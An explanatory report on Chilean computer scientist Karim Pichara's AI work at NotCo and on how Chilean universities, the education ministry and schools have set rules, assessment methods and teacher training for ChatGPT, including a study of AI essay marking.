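# Karim Pichara and generative AI in Chilean schools and universities

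## Karim Pichara's work and his recorded statements on AI in education

Karim Pichara is a Chilean computer scientist and a co-founder of NotCo, a company that uses artificial intelligence to design food products. He earned his degrees at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (UC) and began working there in 2010. Before NotCo, he worked mainly on software that helps astronomers classify stars.

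Web and news searches found no public statement by Pichara on ChatGPT in the classroom, though such searches can easily miss a radio interview or a conference talk. His recorded remarks on AI concern food, fragrance and running a technology company.

### Generative AI and the trouble with homework

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to produce text, images or code on request. With ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, the user types a question or an instruction, the system writes a reply, and the user can ask for changes. Teachers set essays to find out whether students have read the material, understood it and can build an argument. The finished essay used to be fair evidence of this, because a student could hardly write it without those abilities or another person's help. Students can now get a passable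 essay from ChatGPT by describing the one they want, so the text alone is weak evidence of any of this.

Students took up generative AI quickly. Diego Martínez, who teaches industrial engineering at the Pontifical Catholic University of Valparaíso, asked his 50 students whether they had used ChatGPT on an assignment and found that all of them had. "There is a new student in the room that is helping everyone," he said in The Irish Times' *Latin American universities embrace ChatGPT despite cheating fears* (2023). Javier Couso, law dean of the Universidad Diego Portales, said in a 2026 article on the opinion site of the Universidad de Las Américas (UDLA) that his students got used to such tools before the faculty had a defined framework for teaching with them.

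The questions that followed went beyond cheating. IES Chile (2023), a research institute, asked whether students would lose certain skills if schools allowed the technology, and whether it was better to ban or regulate such applications. Silvania Mejías Godoy, a sociology lecturer at the Universidad de Chile, argued that ethical frameworks have to cover the process of learning as well as its results. A comment from Pichara would be relevant to these debates.

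### From variable stars to NotCo

Pichara holds an engineering degree and a master's and doctorate in computer science from the Universidad Católica de Chile, and a postgraduate qualification in data science from Harvard, according to *Pia Cassone*, a news page of the university's computer science department. From 2011 he was also a research associate at Harvard's institute for applied computer science, specialising in data mining and machine learning for astronomy, according to CompassList's *Karim Pichara*. *Karim Pichara*, an undated promotional biography for speaking engagements, gives the same account of his Harvard work.

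In astronomy, telescope surveys repeatedly measure the brightness of many stars, and each star's measurements form a curve over time. Different kinds of star produce curves of different shapes. Researchers train a program on curves that astronomers have already labelled, and the program then sorts the rest, because there are too many for people to inspect one by one.

Universidad Católica de Chile's research page *Karim Elías Pichara* lists twelve of his papers from 2019 to 2023. All apply machine learning to astronomy, and none of the titles concerns teaching. Several papers classify variable stars, whose brightness changes over time. Others identify quasars (the very bright centres of distant galaxies) or help choose which objects to examine more closely with another instrument. One paper from 2023 uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, to distinguish the dimming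 caused by a planet crossing its star from false alarms.

NotCo began with a visit in March 2015, when Matías Muchnick, a former banking intern then selling vegan mayonnaise, came to Pichara's office expecting a rejection, according to SOSV's *NotCo's plant-based foods are on store shelves*. In Green Queen's *NotCo's AI is Revolutionising the Food Industry* (2025), Pichara recalls that Muchnick asked whether he had ever imagined an AI that could formulate food, and that he replied by asking how anyone formulates food.

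Sources disagree on when the company started and, to a lesser degree, on who started it. CompassList dates the founding to November 2015. Universidad de Chile's *FEN Alumnus Matías Muchnick and NotCo Headline Forbes Feature on AI's Role* (2026) also gives 2015 and names three founders: Muchnick, Pichara and Pablo Zamora. Several other profiles omit Zamora. The World Economic Forum's *NotCo* gives 2016. The 2015 date is better supported because it matches Pichara's recollection and the account of the March meeting. The 2016 date may reflect a legal or commercial milestone, but the Forum's short profile does not explain it.

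### His present posts

Pichara was NotCo's chief technology officer in late February 2025, when he spoke to Green Queen from the company's San Francisco office. No source from 2026 confirms that he still holds the post, though nothing suggests he has left.

His position at UC is harder to determine. In July 2023, Universidad Católica de Chile's *Claustro profesores Doctorado Cs. de la Ingenieria Computacion* (2023) listed him among the professors of the doctoral programme in computing. The engineering school's directory, Universidad Católica de Chile's *Académicos Ingeniería UC*, still listed him in June 2026, with an email address and a telephone number but no rank or duties. When the computer science department reported on a talk he gave there around the middle of 2024, it introduced him as a former student and NotCo's co-founder, and mentioned that he had flown in from the United States.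 He plainly keeps a formal link with UC, but it is not clear whether he still teaches, and so whether he has had to decide what his own students may do with ChatGPT.

### How Giuseppe works

NotCo's AI system is called Giuseppe, after Giuseppe Arcimboldo, the Italian painter who composed faces out of vegetables. NotCo first used it to find combinations of plant ingredients that would taste like animal products. Pichara told Green Queen that he began by collecting data from the web, assuming it could stand in for flavour and texture, and wrote a first algorithm that generated formulas from it. The team cooked the formulas in small batches. The colours and flavours were "very crazy", he said, but good enough to persuade the team that the approach showed promise.

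The best-known result is NotMilk, which contains pineapple and cabbage. According to AgFunderNews' *NotCo CTO*, Giuseppe identified that pairing as a way to produce lactones, aroma compounds also found in dairy products. A food scientist working from experience would probably not have started with those ingredients, and Pichara doubts that NotCo would have reached the recipe without the software.

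Most of the work is more ordinary, such as reducing the sugar in a manufacturer's product. Removing sugar changes the taste and texture, and repairing the texture may require a new ingredient that alters the cost or the nutritional label. Pichara says human developers tend to fix one variable, test, and move on to the next, which can lead them back to problems they had already solved. Giuseppe searches for a formula that meets all the targets at once. Pichara also describes an earlier stage, in which the AI searches social media and existing products for something that people want but nobody sells.

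NotCo later applied the same approach to scent. It worked with Cramer, a Chilean flavour and fragrance house, to train Giuseppe on tens of thousands of fragrance formulas so that a user could ask in ordinary language for a scent such as an ocean breeze on a tropical island. Pichara told AgFunderNews that the team had to connect everyday words with trade jargon, and then both with knowledge of the molecules. Of everything he has described in public, this tool is the closest to ChatGPT, because it turns a written request into a finished composition. Its output is a perfume formula, though, which people in a laboratory can make and smell.

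NotCo now sells this capability to other firms. Pichara named Mars, Mondelēz, Nestlé and Kraft Heinz among the companies it was working with in 2025. Green Queen reports that updating a product takes three or four months with the technology, instead of three to five years. But when asked about savings, Pichara said NotCo had never compared a whole project with and without AI, because it had used AI from the start. The reported reduction therefore seems to be based on how long large manufacturers usually take, not on a controlled test.

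### What he has said about AI in general

In EY's 2021 profile *Matías Muchnick and Karim Pichara*, published before ChatGPT existed, Pichara described NotCo's mission as creating "the first AI that solves an open problem", one that would let its makers change the world. By 2025 he was calling Giuseppe's first version "a generative AI for actual food formulas", a label few people would have used in 2015.

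A recurring theme in Pichara's later interviews is that AI can consider more options than a person can. He told Green Queen that a developer may know a few hundred relevant formulas, while the possible combinations outnumber the grains of sand on Earth. He called the human approach "super biased" for this reason and thought his own ignorance of food had been an advantage, because it left the first algorithm "totally unbiased". As a general claim about AI, this is too strong, since any system trained on existing data can pick up the biases in that data. His point about the range of options a developer considers is reasonable, and the NotMilk recipe is a fair example.

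The other theme is AI's effect on experts. Pichara told AgFunderNews he predicted that AI would make trained flavour and fragrance scientists much faster, not replace them. A senior specialist who now handles three or four projects might handle 10 or 20. This prediction doesn't carry over to education because it concerns people who already have expertise. Teachers worry about students who have yet to acquire it and may fail to do so if the software does the exercises for them. His prediction is compatible with either welcoming or restricting ChatGPT in schools.

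### The gap on education

Pichara comes closest to the subject in his 2024 talk at UC, because the audience was mostly students. The department billed it as a "fireside chat" and reported a large turnout, including people from postgraduate programmes and other universities. Pichara described the stages of building NotCo and the difficulties its founders had met. He also discussed the role of computer science in the world and how digital tools and knowledge help in setting up a business. The department's account, on the Universidad Católica de Chile's news page, is one paragraph long and contains nothing about ChatGPT in education. A student may well have asked him about it, but the summary would not necessarily include the answer.

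No statement by Pichara has turned up on banning or allowing ChatGPT, assessment and homework, teacher training, the skills that schools should teach, or university policy, so it isn't possible to trace whether his views have changed. The Universidad Católica de Chile's own positions include its *Marco para el Uso de Inteligencia Artificial en Docencia* (2024) and earlier advice, which Visión UC (2023) covered alongside guidance from Chile's Ministry of Education. The university's positions are not evidence of what Pichara, one of its academics, thinks.

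## How Chilean universities and schools have responded to ChatGPT

Chilean universities and the Ministry of Education (Mineduc) have mostly allowed ChatGPT, provided that students declare their use and teachers set the limits. Its use is now routine. The polling firm Cadem found that 79% of students and 76% of teachers use generative AI, according to Cooperativa's radio programme *Congreso Futuro* (2026). The programme's guest was a vice-president of Instructure, which sells the Canvas teaching platform.

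Pizarro Torres (2026), in *¿Estamos formando estudiantes que piensan o que solo preguntan a la IA?*, cites the Universidad de Chile's 2025 admission survey. According to her column, 81% of first-year students use AI for academic purposes, mainly to clear up doubts about course content, while only 18% think it is valid to use it to do assignments. She does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. The two figures are compatible if most students use AI as a tutor, though students answering a university survey also have a reason to say they disapprove of AI-written homework.

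### Permission in 2023

UC chose to allow ChatGPT under conditions rather than ban it or leave the decision to students. Canales Sáez (2023), in *Inteligencia Artificial, ChatGPT y la revolución en el aprendizaje*, explained that UC's academic vice-rectorate supports AI that strengthens teaching and learning, provided that people use it openly and responsibly. Each teacher should state whether a course permits it, and students who use it should cite it. Unauthorised use can count as fraud, for which the student regulations prescribe the lowest grade, 1.0. Canales Sáez also suggested that teachers write the policy with their students, explain any ban, and try their own assignments on ChatGPT first.

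Bans are hard to enforce. Canales Sáez advised against detection software, which uses a text's wording to estimate whether a machine wrote it. She considered the products unreliable and linguistically biased, and expected them to become outdated as the AI changed.

Mineduc was more enthusiastic. The ministry's *Guía para Docentes*, published in May 2023, presents ChatGPT as a classroom assistant whose work people have to supervise. Much of the guide consists of prompts that readers can copy. In one, a physics teacher asks for five simple activities on how light travels. In another, a teacher asks for openings of fantasy stories for third-year primary pupils to finish. In a third, a student learning English types a faulty sentence and asks whether it is right.

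These examples differ in how much work they leave to the pupil. In the story exercise, the children still do the writing that the curriculum requires. The English learner may study the correction or just copy it, so the ministry wanted teachers to know about such use. It also warned about invented answers, gender stereotypes and typing in private information. The guide appeared six months after ChatGPT, too early for much classroom evidence.

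### Thomas Puzia's astrobiology course

At UC, Thomas Puzia of the astrophysics institute asked his astrobiology students to use tools such as ChatGPT. The tasks, according to Riquelme Silva's *¿Cómo usar (sin abusar) el ChatGPT?*, were looking for references, checking the titles of books and articles, summarising large amounts of literature and preparing slides. Puzia ruled out copying and pasting. He told the students to use the software to understand and verify the material, and to practise logic and self-criticism.

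Puzia thought the students understood the material better, gave better presentations and performed better overall. He also thought the tools left them more time for concepts and how they relate. But these are one teacher's impressions, and the article does not compare the students with an earlier class or report any test taken without the software. Better slides are particularly weak evidence, since the students had AI help in making them. Better understanding would matter more, but Riquelme Silva does not report how Puzia judged it.

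Canales Sáez advised against using ChatGPT to search for literature, because the free version had no data after 2021. A student who follows Puzia's instruction to verify can catch an invented reference by looking it up in a library catalogue. A bad summary is harder to catch, because checking it means reading the paper. Chantal Jouannet, director of UC's teaching development centre, suggested that students criticise a text written by ChatGPT, which makes checking the main task, although students could also ask ChatGPT to write the criticism.

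### UC's current rules

Universidad Católica de Chile's 2024 framework, the latest university-wide text found in searches, lets teachers decide whether to use AI. It recommends that those who do publish the agreed limits on Canvas and consider students who cannot pay for the better versions. At least two parts of the university have since adopted firmer rules.

The Instituto de Sociología UC is the stricter of the two. Its *Política de uso ético de Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (2025) bars first-year undergraduates from using generative AI so that they learn the basic skills without it. In other courses, each teacher must state whether AI is forbidden, permitted or recommended, and for which tasks. Students who use it must attach a note naming the tools and the purposes, and the teacher may give a paper without this note the lowest grade.

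The law faculty also leaves the decision to the teacher, but under Derecho UC's *Guía Ética para el uso de Inteligencia Artificial Generativa* (2026), if the teacher has set no rule, students may use AI for translation, images and similar work that does not replace their own thinking. They must declare the tool, its version and its purpose, and keep complete records of their exchanges for at least three months after the course ends. A student who omits the declaration or fails to keep the records risks the penalties for plagiarism. The records mostly help honest students defend themselves, since a dishonest student can leave out the incriminating conversation.

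Juan Carlos de la Llera, who became rector of UC in March 2025, created a Vicerrectoría de Inteligencia Digital (vice-rectorate for digital intelligence) within his first seven months. He said in El Mercurio's *La UC consolida su liderazgo en innovación y transferencia* (2025) that he wanted the university to lead the transition to AI, using it to strengthen teaching and extend research while keeping technology at the service of people.

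UC Chile's *Office of the Vice President for Digital Intelligence* lists a catalogue of digital resources and Nodo IA, which offers workshops, materials and a community for students, academics and staff. UC Chile's *Academic unit* features AyudantIA, a set of tutoring chatbots that professors tailor to their own courses, among the office's news. UC provides chatbots for some courses, while its sociology institute keeps first-year students away from generative AI altogether. The two policies can coexist, but students who take courses in several faculties have to keep track of the differences.

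### Essays, oral examinations and drafts

A teacher can say in one sentence of the syllabus whether students may use ChatGPT, but assessing their work is harder. Nobody watches a student write a take-home essay, so ChatGPT may have corrected the grammar or written the whole text. Online tests have the same weakness. In Mexico, applicants to the national university, UNAM, scored far above the historical average on an online admission test of 120 multiple-choice questions. The results raised suspicions of AI use, according to La Prensa Austral's *Entre caída de asistencia, plagios y el desafío ético* (2026).

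Both sets of UC rules allow oral questioning. Sociology teachers may call students in without notice to explain a paper and may base the final grade on that explanation. Law teachers may question students about their work in a similar way. This tests whether students understand what they handed in but does not prove that they wrote it, since a student could study an AI-written essay before the interview, though they would learn something by doing so. The main drawback is time. At 15 minutes per student, questioning a class of 50 takes twelve and a half hours. Nervous speakers may also do worse than they deserve. Questioning only the doubtful cases takes less time, but then teachers choose whom to question based on their own suspicions.

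Supervised writing is the most direct test of unaided work. It needs a room, an invigilator and perhaps two hours, and marking takes about as long as for any other essay. But two hours give students little time to find sources or rethink a flawed argument, and they write long essays partly to learn those skills.

Students can still do that longer work if teachers grade drafts. Canales Sáez recommended assessing work that continues through the semester, so that the teacher can follow its development and notice inconsistencies. Drafts also show how well students plan, revise and respond to criticism. However, the teacher has to read each paper more than once, and a student can ask ChatGPT for a rough first version and a better second one. A short conversation with the student about what changed between drafts would make them harder to fake.

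Supervised writing is probably the best use of resources for a large first-year class. It cannot replace a thesis, so for theses universities have to rely more on supervision, oral defence and disclosure. Universidad de Chile's *Lineamientos para el uso transparente de inteligencia artificial en tesis* (2026) includes provisions on declaring AI use.

### Can AI do the marking?

Oral examinations and repeated drafts would be more practical if software did some of the marking. In 2023, Mineduc suggested that teachers use ChatGPT as a marking assistant. A British study now provides detailed evidence on how well this works.

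*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared AI marks with the official marks on 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. According to the University of Cambridge, 125 students had submitted the assignments between 2022 and 2025. In March 2026 the researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them.

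The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the instructions for each model. They tested 27 versions on each model, varying how much of the marking criteria to include, what information to give about the usual spread of grades, and how the model should arrive at a mark. They then tested each model's most accurate version on the other 608 assignments. They gave the models no marked examples.

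The table gives the results for a weighted average of the three models' marks. British universities sort marks out of 100 into classes, from First (70 and above) down to Fail (below 40). A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the AI and the human markers put the assignments in the same order.

| University | Assignments tested | Same class as human marker | Average gap in marks | Rank correlation |
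| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge | 106 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.68 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.48 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.39 |

Human markers also disagree with each other. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on psychology degrees in which the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. The AI's correlation was well within that range at Cambridge, at the bottom of it at Nottingham and below it at Manchester Metropolitan.

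The largest problem was that the models pulled all marks towards the middle. Where human markers put two assignments ten points apart, the models typically put them only about three points apart. They gave work that humans had marked below 50 almost 12 points too many on average, and First-class work almost 12 too few, which can easily deprive a good student of a First.

Telling the models to avoid favouring marks in the middle of the range did not improve any of them. Neither did including the full marking criteria, which made Gemini clearly worse. Averaging the three models' marks did not remove the problem because the models tended to make the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Each model gave nearly the same marks when the researchers repeated the exercise, so random variation did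 not explain the problem.

The models' marks were also more closely related to surface features of the writing than the human marks were. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 such features, including length, vocabulary and sentence structure. The combined AI mark correlated reliably with 20 of them and the human mark with five. This suggests that a student could gain marks from an AI by writing more and in a more elaborate style. It does not prove that the models ignored the arguments, because better students may also write in more complex sentences.

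Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports on a smaller study in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays. As in the psychology study, the AI inflated the marks of weak essays and marked down strong ones. However, its average marks were usually higher than the human ones, whereas in the psychology study they were lower. A university therefore cannot correct AI marks by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points taken from another study.

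These results may not hold more widely, because the human marks were imperfect, the essays came from one discipline in one country, and a system shown marked local examples might do better. AI companies have also released newer models since March. A Chilean university would have to test AI marking on its own essays, and the research team recommends such local testing in OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*. In the team's focus groups, some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. The team lists oral examinations among the things academics could do with the time saved. On these results, universities should not count on that saving for grades that matter, although AI comments on a practice draft would carry less risk.

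### Training teachers

Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, a private Chilean university, has concentrated on training its academics. It developed a course called ConectIA: Habilidades para la academia del futuro ("skills for the academia of the future") with Cenia, Chile's national AI centre. Soledad Arellano, the vice-rector for academic affairs and research, said in a La Tercera article that UDLA reproduces that the aim is for professors to learn to use generative AI "critically and strategically" in teaching, research and redesigning courses. She gave no results. UC and Microsoft have a separate initiative with the same name, which promotes AI adoption in Chile, according to UC Chile's *Strategic axis*.

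The Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María studied the matter with volunteer teachers from its five sites. USM (2026) concluded in the resulting leaflet that the gap was mainly pedagogical and ethical, and that very small groups of teachers who learn from one another were highly effective. Volunteers are likely to be keener than their colleagues, so the groups may work less well when attendance is compulsory. The leaflet also contains questions a teacher can answer in any assignment, including what students may use AI for, which part must be their own and how they should check the result.

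Schools have barely begun official planning for AI. Valdivia (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial en los planes de mejoramiento educativo*, analysed all 6,221 school improvement plans reported for 2025. By law, schools may spend a particular state subsidy only on measures in their plan. Just 69 plans, or 1.1%, mentioned AI. Of the 95,769 activities in the plans, 104 involved AI.

Valdivia sorted those activities by type and by depth, from learning about AI to building it into how a school works. Of the activities he could classify by type, 62.8% were training for teachers and 20.9% concerned teaching itself. Most of the rest concerned management. Technical and vocational schools made up over 40% of the schools that mentioned AI, though they are less than 10% of the system. Valdivia thinks their closer ties to industry may explain this.

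Valdivia cites TALIS 2024, an international OECD survey in which half of Chilean teachers said they had used AI in their work during the previous year, compared with an OECD average of 36%. He takes the near-absence of AI from the plans as a sign of how school leaders are responding to a change already under way in their classrooms.

That reading is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. Valdivia does not explain how he identified the AI activities, though even if he missed half of the relevant plans, the true share would be only about 2%. The bigger limitation, which he acknowledges, is that plans record intentions. A teacher can prepare a worksheet with the free version of ChatGPT without the school listing it in a plan. But training costs money, and judging by the figures, very few schools had arranged to spend their subsidy on it.

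### Skills, and the case for waiting

Those who favour teaching students to use AI point out that students already use it. Pizarro Torres writes that every semester she sees many students accept AI's answers without asking whether they are correct. Mineduc proposed an exercise in which the teacher puts requests to ChatGPT in front of the class and the pupils discuss whether each answer is accurate, how they could check it and whether it repeats a stereotype. Javier Couso's law faculty at the Universidad Diego Portales has introduced a first-semester workshop on academic uses of AI.

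Checking an answer takes knowledge, though. A pupil who knows no history will not notice that a date looks wrong. In the Comunidad Académica Interdisciplinaria's *Carta abierta a las candidaturas a la Rectoría* (2026), fifty academics and staff at the Universidad de Chile called for AI skills across the university while protecting critical reading, argument and independent intellectual work. UC's sociologists have in effect put these in sequence, with a year of basic skills before any AI.

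Pablo Barceló, a UC academic and principal investigator at Cenia, has objected to the haste, criticising a prevailing attitude of "adoption or death". Unlike Pichara, he has addressed the subject directly, in *Carta a la directora / IA en educación* (The Clinic, 2026). He argues that AI has to serve people, and asks which evidence of learning is still reliable, which mental effort courses should deliberately protect, and what a grade measures when it depends on the tool a student can get. He does not propose a ban. Cenia is producing free resources for teachers, and Barceló wants to build up evidence through such work.

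Valdivia is more impatient, arguing that a scientific consensus would probably take longer than the next generation of tools. He wants schools to share what they learn as they go, through networks and a national collection of experiences. He is right about the pace, but the collection could easily fill up with reports like Puzia's, in which a teacher likes results that nobody has measured. UC could get better evidence without waiting years by offering an AyudantIA tutor to some sections of a large course and not to others, then comparing the students' results in the same supervised examination.

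Until someone does this, the rule of thumb in the Universidad de Concepción's *Uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026) is a sensible default. If the tool does exactly what the student is supposed to learn, practise or demonstrate, the teacher should restrict it or redesign the task. Under that rule, a history student could use ChatGPT to correct the spelling in an essay, but a child in a spelling lesson could not.
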